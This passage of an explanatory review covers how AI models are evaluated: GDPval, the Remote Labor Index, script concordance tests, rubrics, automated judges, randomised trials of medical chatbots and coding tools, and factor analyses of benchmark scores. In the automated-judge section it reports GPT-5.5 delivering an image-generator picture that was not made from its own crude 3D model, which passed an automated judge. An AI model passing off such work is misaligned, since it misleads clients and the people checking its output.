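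"Accuracy" here means accuracy as the user saw it. Twenty minutes is hardly enough to check a literature review for invented references, even for someone who knows the field. The researchers also did not measure whether using the model improved the students' work, which would require a controlled trial.

To deal with outliers, Guo and colleagues removed raters whose rankings correlated below 0.4 with those of other raters of the same model. This removes people who clicked at random, but it may also remove people who had an unusual but good reason for disliking a popular model. The remaining ratings then overstate how much users agree. Repeating a question or looking for implausibly fast answers would be safer, since neither check depends on agreeing with the majority.

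The researchers also gave the conversations to ten language models and asked them to predict whether the human rating was low, medium or high. The best model, GPT-5.2, was right 51.5% of the time. Random guessing would be right about 33% of the time, and several models scored close to that. When predicting ratings of the information's reliability, GPT-5.2 was right only 34% of the time.

Guo and colleagues conclude that models can't replace human raters. Their results support this for the models and instructions they tried, but a second person reading the same conversation might not have done much better. The models saw only a transcript, and one student may give a 4 where another would give a 5. Without a human score on the same prediction task, we can't tell how much of the 48.5% error comes from poor judgement and how much from differences in personal taste.

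### GDPval: office work compared blind

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) uses professionals as judges. It contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and property management. People with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks based on their own past work. Each task would take an expert about seven hours on average.

In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment company has to prepare a quotation for a possible customer. The model receives the customer's request and a price list, and has to look up the relevant World Health Organization standards and produce a spreadsheet. The instructions contain everything else it needs.

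For the 220 public tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared the model's work with a professional's, without labels showing which was which. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Each model did each task three times, and three experts judged each attempt, so a model's score for a task is based on nine comparisons. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the original study, with 47.6% wins or ties. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had the top score of 74% (60% wins and 14% ties), according to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review from the research group Epoch AI.

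Two experts agreed about 71% of the time. Averaging three experts' judgments reduces the effect of one expert's odd preference, but not the effect of a preference all three share.

GDPval's win rate counts all losses equally, whether the work was usable or dangerous. When other experts reviewed work by GPT-5 that had lost, they most often rated it acceptable but weaker than the human version. They rated 23% of it better than the human version, which is consistent with the level of disagreement between graders. They rated about 29% bad or worse, including roughly 3% that would have been catastrophic in real use, for example by giving a wrong diagnosis.

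Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated how much time a model could save. GPT-5 produced its work about 90 times faster than a person, but somebody has to check it. If the expert checks one attempt and redoes the task whenever the attempt is worse than their own work, the expected time is

T = M + R + (1 − w)H

M is the model's time, R is the time for checking, w is the model's win rate, and H is the expert's own time. With about 4 minutes for GPT-5, 109 for checking, a win rate of 39% and 404 minutes for the expert, T is about 360 minutes, a saving of 11% rather than 99%. For GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of comparisons, the expert would have been quicker working alone. These estimates somewhat understate the value of usable drafts, since the formula assumes the expert discards them, but they also leave out the harm from a catastrophic mistake that the expert misses.

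### The Remote Labor Index: would a client accept it?

The Remote Labor Index comes from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, the two organisations behind Humanity's Last Exam. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collected 240 finished projects, mostly from freelancers on Upwork. The freelancers supplied the client's brief, the files they had worked from, and what they delivered. The average project had taken 28.9 hours and cost $633, though half cost $200 or less. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with the central stone replaced by one of a different cut, plus realistic pictures of the ring in two colours of gold.

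Three evaluators compare the model's work with the freelancer's. Each judges whether the model's work fulfils the brief at least as well and whether a reasonable client would accept it, and the majority decides. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. The comparison isn't blind, because the evaluators know that the freelancer's work is the reference. This could make them strict, although a client who hired a model would also know that a model did the work.

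Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, compared with 71% for GDPval, but this is almost no evidence that they would agree on which work should pass. The best system at the time passed only 2.5% of projects, and two evaluators who each rejected 97.5% of the work at random would agree about 95% of the time (0.975² + 0.025²). The evaluators' comparisons between two AI systems are better evidence. With three possible answers, they agreed 56.9% of the time, compared with 33% by chance, and chose opposite winners in only 5.9% of cases.

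Scores have risen quickly since then:

| When | Best system | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The July figure comes from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the November figure comes from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 20.8% in the same comparison, about half of Fable 5.2's score.

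Part of the rise before November came from a better test setup. The first systems had one hour per project and little of the right software. By July, systems had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs, and a second AI agent that criticised the work until it accepted the result or the money ran out. The setup doesn't explain the whole rise, since Opus 4.5 had much more time and software than the first systems and still scored only about 4%. But the doubling from Opus 4.8 (8.3%) to Fable 5 isn't purely a difference between models, because Fable 5, which costs more to run, had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the others.

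### Why the two tests gave such different results

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both compare models' output with real professional work, and count output as a success if it is at least as good as the professional's. In the original studies, GPT-5 succeeded in 39% of its comparisons on GDPval and 1.7% of projects on the Remote Labor Index. In February 2026, the best scores on the two tests were still far apart, at 74% and 4%.

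The scoring rules probably don't explain the gap. On GDPval, work that a client would happily use still loses if the professional's version is better. A reasonable client might accept some of that work, so the Remote Labor Index's scoring should, if anything, be more lenient.

Brand and Burnham partly attribute the low scores to the length of the projects, which is a more natural explanation. GPT-5 and the other models in the original GDPval study won less often on longer tasks. However, when the Center for AI Safety grouped the freelance projects by how long they had taken people, newer models passed long ones about as often as short ones. A professional may quickly transcribe a piece of music that a model can't, and a model may take minutes to write a program that takes a person many hours.

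The kind of work seems to matter most. GDPval consists largely of research and writing, usually delivered as documents, spreadsheets and slides. The freelance projects lean towards 3D models, animation, audio and design. Evaluators needed to see or hear the result in a web browser, so the benchmark's designers excluded work such as back-end programming, which models are good at. Models at the time were weak at the work that remained. Some had to make videos with a separate video generator that garbled text, and others couldn't use Photoshop because it doesn't run on Linux. In the first study, 17.6% of the AI systems' deliverables had problems with corrupted files and 35.7% were incomplete.

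The 74% applies to well-described office tasks, and the 4% to multimedia projects that someone could finish alone, so neither percentage is the share of "real work" that AI can do. The Remote Labor Index started from 64 categories of freelance work and ended with 23. According to Brand and Burnham, the Index covers only a small part of remote labour, and the office tasks cover only a small part of economic output.

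Their review also includes APEX-Agents, a set of tasks in banking, consulting and corporate law from the company Mercor. The best score in February was 30%, between those for the other two. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* now lists 75.5% for Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5, but the benchmark has since moved to version 1.1, so changes to the tasks could explain some of the rise.

### Script concordance: using disagreement as the key

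GDPval averages experts' conflicting judgments, and the Remote Labor Index takes a majority vote. The script concordance test, used in medical schools, preserves the disagreement. *Script Concordance Tests* (Fournier, Demeester and Charlin, 2008) describes it as a way to test clinical reasoning under uncertainty. The test-taker reads a short case and a possible diagnosis or treatment, then receives new information and rates how it changes their assessment, typically on a scale from −2 to +2.

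Suppose a patient has sudden chest pain and the doctor is considering a blood clot in the lung. The doctor then learns that the patient got off a 12-hour flight yesterday. Of ten experienced doctors on a panel, six say that this makes a clot somewhat more likely (+1), three say much more likely (+2), and one says it makes no difference (0). In the usual scoring method, an answer earns the number of panel members who gave it, divided by the number who gave the most popular answer:

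| Answer | Panel members | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| +2 | 3 | 0.50 |
| +1 | 6 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.17 |
| −1 or −2 | 0 | 0 |

An eleventh doctor from the same population would score 0.77 on average (0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.17). So good doctors don't score 100%, and a model that did would match the panel's most popular answers more closely than the panel's own members do.

Lambert, Gagnon and colleagues (2009), in *The script concordance test in radiation oncology*, gave such a test to 155 people. Medical students averaged 51.6, trainee specialists 71.2 and radiation oncologists 76.7. We would expect this order if the test measures something doctors learn from experience. The groups overlap, though. The trainees' standard deviation was 9.5, so if their scores followed a bell curve, about 28% of them scored above the oncologists' average.

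The test was also reliable, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.90 out of 1. Alpha measures how consistently the questions separate strong and weak test-takers. Lambert and colleagues had first cut the test from 90 questions to 70, and dropping questions that fit badly tends to raise alpha, so it might be slightly lower for a new group of test-takers.

This design is useful for language models because it tests whether they give a new fact the right weight. A model can list the causes of lung clots and still be wrong about how much one long flight should worry a doctor. The same design would work for the midnight party. Someone first asks how to get the neighbours to be quiet, then adds that one of them threatened her last week. A panel of mediators could judge how far that should change the advice to knock on the door.

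The key's quality still depends on the panel. If one of the ten doctors moved from +1 to +2, the credit for +2 would jump from 0.50 to 0.80. A larger panel would make the credits more stable, but it wouldn't correct an outdated belief that most doctors shared. If panels rarely choose −2 or +2, a model can also collect partial credit without weighing the facts by always giving moderate answers. Test designers can guard against this by including enough cases in which an extreme answer is right, and by checking what a test-taker would score by giving the same answer every time.

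### Graders' taste for style and length

People who compare two pieces of work respond to appearance as well as content. In the original GDPval results, Claude Opus 4.1 had a higher overall score than GPT-5. Claude did especially well on formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly.

Patwardhan and colleagues then told GPT-5 to convert its files to images and check them for faults before handing them in. More than half of its PDFs had previously contained stray black squares. The squares disappeared, and its win rate rose by five percentage points. This made the product better for clients, who do care about black squares, without improving the model's knowledge of accountancy or law. Treating the win rate as a measure of professional reasoning would therefore be misleading.

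A model's style can also reveal its identity to blinded graders. OpenAI's models often used long dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok sometimes gave its own name. A grader who recognised a model could favour or penalise it. The researchers removed the names from files but did not edit the text, since that would have changed the work they were testing.

On the Arena, a longer answer can win because it looks more thorough. One remedy is to replace d in the formula with d + bx, where x is the difference in length and b is the number of points that voters give for each extra unit of length. If the votes show that an answer twice as long gains 40 points, two equally good models would split the votes 56 to 44 when one writes twice as much, and the adjusted ratings would exclude that advantage. The Arena has offered a ranking with this kind of "style control" since 2024.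 It may correct too much, because some answers are longer because they contain more useful information. Asking graders to score correctness and presentation separately, as Guo and colleagues did with their nine qualities, avoids that problem but takes more of the graders' time.

### Rubrics that reward a list of points

A rubric lists what good work should contain and gives points for each item. It makes graders more consistent and lets someone without much expertise do some of the marking. But a model can earn most of the points with work that nobody would use. For example, a contract summary might include nine of the ten listed items but omit the client's deadline to cancel.

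Mazeika and colleagues tried using a detailed rubric for each freelance project but dropped the rubrics because work could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards. This was a particular problem in design, where it is hard to write down in advance what makes a logo good. They switched to asking only whether a client would accept the result.

Rubrics and overall preferences can also rank models differently. Anthropic publishes both for AA-Briefcase, a test of knowledge work. Fable 5.2 leads Opus 5.5 on the rubric, 66.1% to 61.2%, but trails it by 15 rating points in head-to-head comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that gap means Opus 5.5 would be preferred about 52% of the time, so the reversal may be due to chance, but Fable 5.2's five-point lead on the rubric still didn't give it a lead in preference.

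Rubrics work better for tasks with checkable facts. On APEX-Agents, for example, a grader checks whether a valuation comes to the right number or whether a law applies to a data breach. For other work, designers could make some rubric items essential, so that missing one fails the whole task, and also ask for an overall verdict.

### Models as judges

Human judges are slow and expensive, so several groups have tried to replace them. OpenAI trained a model to compare GDPval deliverables. It agreed with human experts 66% of the time, nearly as often as two experts agreed with each other (71%). A model that agrees with experts on single comparisons can still be biased towards one kind of system.

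The Center for AI Safety found this kind of bias on the Remote Labor Index. Its automated judge opened each file in the appropriate program and decided whether a client would accept the work. The researchers adjusted the judge until it passed about 3% of the work from four older systems, as human evaluators had. They then used it on two newer models.

| Model | Passed by people | Passed by the automated judge |
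|---|---|---|
| Four older systems | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

Even if the judge passed every GPT-5.5 project that people had accepted, about two-thirds of its passes would be wrong. One of GPT-5.5's projects suggests why. The client wanted pictures of a redesigned bathroom made from a 3D model. GPT-5.5 produced a crude, untextured model and used an image generator to make an attractive picture that wasn't made from that model. To notice this, a judge has to open the 3D file and inspect it, and current AI models are poor at using 3D software. Human evaluators could miss it too, since they spent only about 11 minutes on each project in the first study.

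The automated judge ranked the systems in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90, so it could help developers see whether a new version is better than the last one. A claim that a model can do a certain share of the work still requires people to judge a fresh random sample of each new model's output, because a correction based on older models stops working as mistakes become harder to see.

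### Work without colleagues or follow-up questions

In all these work tests, the model gets its instructions once and submits its work once. An accountant would ask which year the client meant, and a designer would send a sketch before working 20 hours on the final version. GDPval leaves out tasks that depend on talking to other people or on unwritten knowledge, and the Remote Labor Index leaves out tutoring, project management and anything else that needs a client or a team.

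Patwardhan and colleagues tested how much the careful instructions helped by cutting them to 42% of their original length on average, removing details such as where in the files to find a figure and what format to use. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it had trouble working out the missing context. The experts did not redo the tasks with the shorter instructions. A person might also do worse with them, but in an office could ask somebody for the missing details.

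APEX-Agents recreates some of the clutter of real work by hiding the relevant documents among duplicates and files from unrelated projects. Brand and Burnham are unsure how realistic this artificial clutter is. It tests whether a model can find the right file, but not whether it can use information that workers pick up in conversation, such as a colleague's remark that the file is out of date.

Another solution is for an organisation to test models on its own work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes tasks that staff at Epoch AI do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The models have to gather the context themselves, and staff hold them to the standards they would apply to a colleague. The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65% of the rubric points on average. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2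 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six models, including the two newest, and none met the standard for an employee.

Of these tests, this one probably comes closest to what an employer would want to know, but it covers one small research organisation whose staff wrote the tasks and did the judging. Other employers can more safely reuse the method than assume the result applies to them. A law firm or hospital that used the method would learn about its own work, but would have to repeat the test with each new model, which would take many hours of its most experienced people's time.

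## Trials of people working with models

Someone who asks a chatbot for help must decide what to tell it and then what to do with its answer. If either step goes wrong, a model that scores well on its own may be of little use. Randomised trials, in which only some people get the model's help, can show whether this happens.

### Medical advice for the public

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about people who fall ill in everyday life, such as a 20-year-old student who suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. Participants imagined being the patient and chose one of five courses of action: self-care, a routine doctor's appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. They also named the medical conditions behind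 their choice.

The three doctors agreed on the right course of action for each scenario. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. Participants got credit for naming at least one condition on the combined list.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group. People in the control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each participant completed up to two scenarios, which gave 600 responses per group. The researchers also gave each model the full text of the scenarios and asked it the same questions directly.

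| | GPT-4o (%) | Llama 3 (%) | Command R+ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right course of action, model alone | 64.7 | 48.8 | 55.5 |
| Relevant condition, model alone | 94.7 | 99.2 | 90.8 |
| Relevant condition, mentioned in conversation with a participant | 65.7 | 67.0 | 73.2 |

On average, the models alone named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time, but participants who used them did so less than 34.5% of the time. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times those of participants with a model. If a third of the participants with a model succeeded, that would put the control group at about 47%. Participants with a model chose the right course of action less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group.

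### Where the information got lost

The table shows a first loss, from 95% to 69%, when the models had to rely on what participants told them. The second loss was larger, as participants gave a relevant condition in their final answer at most half as often as the models had mentioned one.

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information that the model needed, and the participant mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. One person with the gallstones scenario never said where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

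Two participants sent GPT-4o similar messages about the headache, which in the scenario came from bleeding around the brain. GPT-4o told the first to seek emergency care and the second to lie down in a dark room. Only the first had said that the headache came on suddenly, which is an important warning sign, though the paper presents the different advice as inconsistency. The model's failure was not asking the second participant how the headache began. Doctors interview patients because patients often don't know which symptoms matter.

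The second loss came when participants chose among the models' suggestions. The models mentioned 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, of which 34.0% were relevant. Participants' final answers contained 1.33 conditions on average, of which 38.7% were relevant, so their choices were only slightly better than random picks from the models' suggestions. Part of this loss comes from the scoring, since a shorter list has fewer chances to include a relevant condition.

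Better communication would have helped less with choosing the course of action. The models alone were right only 56.3% of the time, so even perfect communication would have raised the participants' accuracy by about 13 points.

### Why exam questions and simulated patients did not predict this

The researchers tested the models on 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions as the scenarios. The models mostly scored above 60%, roughly the pass mark. For each of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the researchers compared the model's score with the accuracy of the people who had used it. The model's score was higher than its users' accuracy in identifying conditions in all 30 comparisons, and higher than their accuracy in choosing a course of action in 26. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the exam questions while its users scored under 20%.

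The exam scores were also largely uncorrelated with the users' results. This is weaker evidence than the size of the gap, because some topics had so few questions (six on tinnitus and ten on bleeding around the brain) that chance could have hidden a modest correlation.

The writer of an exam question has already selected the important symptoms, described them in medical terms and listed the possible answers. The trial's scenarios deliberately included irrelevant details about the patient's life and medical history, and participants had to decide what to tell the model. This step went wrong in the trial, and the exam left it out. The exam therefore had poor criterion validity as a test of advising the public, although it may have measured medical knowledge quite well.

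Simulated patients did much better than real people, though they seem a natural substitute because they can hold a conversation. The researchers had GPT-4o play a patient without medical knowledge, who consulted each model and then answered the two questions. Over 300 conversations, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time.

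The simulated patients also varied far less than real users. In 26 of the 30 combinations, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or none did. When they did 30 points better on one scenario than on another, real users of GPT-4o did only about 10 points better. Their success at naming conditions had no relationship to that of real users. Ten runs of one model are a poor substitute for ten people, who forget different symptoms and ask different questions. A better simulation might predict more, but researchers would have to compare it with real users to find out.

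The trial also has limits. The participants were not ill and earned £2.25 each, so they may have tried less hard or stayed calmer than someone in pain. The control group could use an unusually good public website, which people in other countries may not have. The researchers collected the data between August and October 2024. Newer models may generate better questions, so the results are weak evidence about what would happen now.

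The trial tested whether people got useful help from the models, and found that people did not. These results are not evidence that the models reasoned badly about medicine, since the same models did well when they had the whole case.

### Experienced programmers and early-2025 tools

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial with the opposite kind of user. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing a reported bug, which took about two hours each. For nearly every task, a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI. The researchers then estimated

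S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

The programmers predicted that being allowed to use AI would reduce their completion time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had reduced it by 20%. It had actually increased their completion time by 19%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted reductions of 39% and 38%, respectively.

Screen recordings show that the programmers spent less of their time writing code when AI was allowed, and more of it writing prompts, waiting and checking the results. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. They also knew their projects extremely well, including unwritten rules that the AI did not know, so they had less to gain from help than a newcomer would.

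The trial and the coding benchmarks used different standards, which could explain why this result seems at odds with the models' high benchmark scores. In preliminary tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet working alone could often write the core of a change correctly, but it left out documentation, tests or formatting that the projects required. A benchmark that checks only whether the code works would count some of these attempts as successes, but the programmers in the trial had to complete the missing parts too.

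The trial had high ecological validity because the programmers did their own work to their projects' usual standards. But only 16 took part, so the estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The tools they used are also now nearly two years old.

### The follow-up that programmers avoided

METR (2026) started a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial. Those ten took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new recruits took an estimated 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more, so both intervals include zero.

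The bigger problem was that many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said that they held back some tasks because they might have had to do them without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the problem worse.

Suppose a programmer has ten two-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the rest. The true saving is 4 hours out of 20, or 20%. If the programmer holds back from the trial three of the four tasks that AI speeds up, the trial would measure a saving of 1 hour out of 14, or 7%.

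The data fit this pattern. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated that AI saved 6% of the time overall, but 12% on tasks that programmers had expected it to shorten substantially. Time also became harder to measure, because some people worked on something else while an AI agent finished the first task. METR thinks that AI probably speeds up these programmers more than it did in early 2025, but considers its data very weak evidence for how much.

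Surveying people is easier than running a trial but less reliable. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of how much AI multiplied the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. Both answers can be sincere, since a researcher may build an interactive chart in a fraction of the usual time even though the project hardly needed one. But participants in the first trial overestimated their time savings by about 40 percentage points, so the survey can't replace a measurement.

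### More code, fewer extra releases

Company records avoid the refusal problem because nobody has to give up AI to produce them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had asked in June 2025 for output to double within a year. The company counted pull requests, which are proposed code changes, and the monthly average per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

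Some of that rise may have had other causes, so the researchers compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change in colleagues' output over the same months. Their main estimate is a 46% increase, made up of a jump of about 12% at the start and a larger gain that grew with use. This is weaker evidence of cause than random assignment would give, because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, and more productive people may use more AI.

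The developers don't seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. The drawback was in code review, where a colleague checks a change before it goes in. Each reviewer's load doubled, the share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with written human comments fell from about 39% to 21%. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which suggests that obvious faults did not become more common, but this doesn't rule out an increase in faults that take years to surface.

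The company placed no limits on spending for AI tools, and He and colleagues regard their estimates as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average. The gain was 44% in the company's newer code but only about 12% in its older code, too small to distinguish from zero. This fits the first METR trial, in which people worked on large, mature projects.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked output from code changes to released software, using data on more than 100,000 developers. They matched each person who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier. With all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work on their own, developers made 180% more commits and worked on 50% more projects, but released only 30% more software.

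The contrast between 180% and 30% is slightly unfair. Eastwood points out in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for the most autonomous agents, which can't release software directly. Without those agents, coding activity rose by 140%, so the better comparison is 140% against 30%, which is still a large gap.

Demirer and colleagues explain it by human bottlenecks. In their model, each stage of production combines the output of the stage before with human effort, and the two are poor substitutes. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. For a single stage with equal weights, a simplification for illustration, this means

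Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where X is the code coming in, H is human effort and Y is what comes out. If X and H both start at 1, doubling the code raises output by only 21%. Even unlimited code would raise it by no more than 26%, because people still have to review and test it.

The explanation is plausible, and the other study supports it, since reviewers there were overloaded. However, the number of releases is an imperfect measure of output, because a team that releases monthly will still publish 12 versions a year if each contains twice as many improvements. The researchers also looked at four app marketplaces, where the number of new apps generally rose but their total use in the first three months did not. That could mean that the extra apps are poor, or that people have not found them yet.

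### Should the person and the model share a score?

Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, argue for more "centaur evaluations", in which people and AI solve tasks together. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, similarly argue that testing models alone steers developers towards replacing people and neglects abilities that matter only when a model works with others, such as asking a good question or admitting doubt. They cite research in which making an AI more accurate made the human-AI team less effective, because people could no longer predict when the AI would be wrong.

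The claim about steering is hard to test because companies have commercial reasons to automate work whatever the benchmarks measure. The claim about neglected abilities has better support, since the medical trial found a kind of failure that a test without users would miss.

The main objection to scoring people and models together is that the score also depends on the interface, the training people receive and their skill with AI. If the medical chatbots had begun by asking where the pain was and when it started, the same models might have done much better. In the first METR trial, only 44% of the programmers had used the main AI tool before, although those who had were slowed down about as much as the others.

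Random assignment solves part of this problem. Participants in the medical trial used the same chat window and did not know which model they had, so a difference between the groups given different models would reflect the models. Even so, Command R+ was the worst of the three at naming conditions when tested without a user, but mentioned a relevant one most often in conversation with participants. The differences in conversation are close to the margin of error, but they give no reason to assume that the model that does best alone also does best with users.

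Kulveit and colleagues would still test models alone. They suggest a trial with four conditions: a person alone, an AI alone, the two working together in real time, and a person who hands over the task and checks it later. Including the first two conditions is a good answer to much of the objection. Without results for the models alone, the medical trial could not have distinguished missing knowledge from poor communication.

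They would use simulated users for quick screening and real users before a system's release. The medical results suggest that even screening needs care, because a developer relying on simulated patients would have expected nearly twice as many people to name a relevant condition as actually did.

A test in which someone chats with a model would reveal little about agents that work alone, like those at the company whose output doubled. AI-labelled pull requests made up about 90% of that company's total by April 2026. It would make more sense to test the agents by themselves, then separately measure how many of their mistakes a reviewer catches when there are twice as many changes to read.

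### Trials take longer than models last

By the time the medical trial appeared in 2026, developers had replaced its models with much stronger ones. The first METR trial became outdated just as quickly. Trials also vary widely in cost. At £2.25 each, the 1,298 members of the public cost about £2,900 in basic pay, while 246 two-hour tasks at $150 an hour cost roughly $74,000. Trials with professionals may also become more expensive, because participants have to do some of the work without AI, which takes longer.

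Bean and colleagues have published their scenarios and conversations, so other researchers could repeat the study with a current model and a similar group of people. They would need to write new scenarios, however, because the old ones may be in the model's training data.

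## Statistical studies of what benchmarks measure

Trials with people take months, but thousands of models already have published benchmark scores. Researchers can use patterns in those scores to work out which abilities the tests share. If models that do well on one mathematics test usually do well on another, but not necessarily on a geography quiz, the two mathematics tests probably measure something more specific than skill at taking tests.

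### From scores to hidden abilities

The usual tool is the latent factor model that psychologists use for human tests. In its simplest form, it is

score = loading × ability + error

The loading is how strongly the score rises with the latent (hidden) ability, and the error covers everything specific to one test, such as a strict answer format. With several abilities, the score is the sum of each ability multiplied by its loading, plus the error. A computer estimates the loadings from the scores alone by finding the values that best reproduce the correlations between tests.

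Suppose two mathematics tests have standardised loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 on one ability and share nothing else. Their scores should then correlate at 0.72 (0.9 × 0.8). If both tests correlate just as strongly with a geography quiz, the data give no reason to assume a separate mathematical ability. Psychologists say tests have convergent validity when they agree with other tests of the same thing, and discriminant validity when they agree less with tests of other things.

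In an exploratory analysis, any test can load on any factor, and the researchers name each factor afterwards by looking at the tests with the highest loadings on it. In a confirmatory analysis, they decide in advance which tests belong together and check whether the scores fit that grouping.

Item response theory applies similar reasoning to single questions. The chance of a right answer is

P = c + (1 − c)/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

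where θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the question's difficulty, a is how sharply the question separates strong from weak test-takers, and c is the chance of guessing right. With four options, c is 0.25. If a is 1, guessing has these effects:

| Ability minus difficulty | Free answer (%) | Four options (%) |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12 | 34 |
| 0 | 50 | 62.5 |
| 2 | 88 | 91 |

Guessing adds 22 points to the weakest score and 3 to the strongest, so it shrinks the gap between them from 76 points to 57. A model that scores 62.5% on four-option questions may be no more capable than one that scores 50% on free-response questions of the same difficulty.

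### One general factor or three?

Factor analyses of language models' test scores have found different numbers of underlying abilities. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) summarises the two main studies. In 2023, Ryan Burnell and three colleagues analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which they named language modelling, reasoning and comprehension. In 2024, Ilić and Gignac analysed 591 models, which they selected from 3,862 on a public leaderboard, mainly by removing near-duplicates. They first tried to explain the scores using separate abilities taken from a theory of human intelligence, but these did not fit the data. Instead they found one factor with a high loading on every test (0.81 on average), which accounted for 65.6% of the variation. They called it artificial general ability, after the general factor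 that psychologists find in human test scores.

The two results are more similar than they look. Ilić and Gignac's final model also has a smaller second factor, for reading, writing and specialist knowledge. Burnell's three factors overlap, since comprehension correlates at 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling. One can describe overlapping factors as separate abilities or as one general ability with variations, and the choice is partly a matter of taste. Burnell's result is the weaker of the two, because it comes from only 29 models and reached 0.70 on a common index of fit, where the usual minimum is 0.90.

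The results also depend on which models are tested, because a factor can appear only if the models differ in it. If every model in a sample reads English equally well, reading explains none of the differences in their scores, and the analysis will not find a reading factor even if every test requires reading. The same is true of an ability that every model lacks. The ADeLe Team, whose own method is described below, gives this as one reason why the studies disagree, along with the narrow choice of tests. It also cites a third analysis, by Epoch AI in 2025, which found two factors using mostly reasoning and mathematics benchmarks. The number of factors therefore reflects how a particular group of models differed on particular tests, and is poor evidence of how many abilities any one model has.

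### Is the general factor just size?

Larger models do better on nearly everything, so a factor that raises every score might simply reflect how many parameters a model has. Psychologists don't have this problem when they study people, who have no parameter count. In Burnell's study, the comprehension factor had a correlation of 0.70 with the logarithm of the number of parameters.

Kearns tested the idea on 4,395 models, from under one billion to over 140 billion parameters, and 19 parts of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of puzzles on things like sarcasm, dates and who is lying. Kearns changed the standard factor model in two ways. One was to convert the scores with a formula like the item response curve, which corrects for guessing and allows for scores that level off near the top. The other was to let size affect the abilities directly:

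ability = w × log(size) + remainder

| Factor model | Error of fit (RMSEA) | Share of largest factor |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.088 | 72% |
| With converted scores | 0.062 | 41% |
| With converted scores and size | 0.068 | 41% |

RMSEA measures how badly a statistical model reproduces the correlations, and values below 0.10 are usually acceptable. Adding size made RMSEA slightly worse but improved the Akaike information criterion, which is better when the model makes the data more likely, with a two-point penalty for each extra parameter. The criterion improved by about 3,300 points, even with a ten-point penalty for the five new parameters.

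Kearns concludes that the general factor is an illusory stand-in for size, but the results support only part of this. The largest factor's share fell from 72% to 41% when Kearns converted the scores, before adding size to the model, so separating out size did not cause that drop. Size also accounts for only 47% of the variation in the standard model's largest factor. When Kearns removed the effect of size from every score, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, which is still substantial. Some of the remaining correlation may come from training, since a small model trained on a lot of good text can beat a larger one, and some may come from near-duplicates, which Kearns left in.

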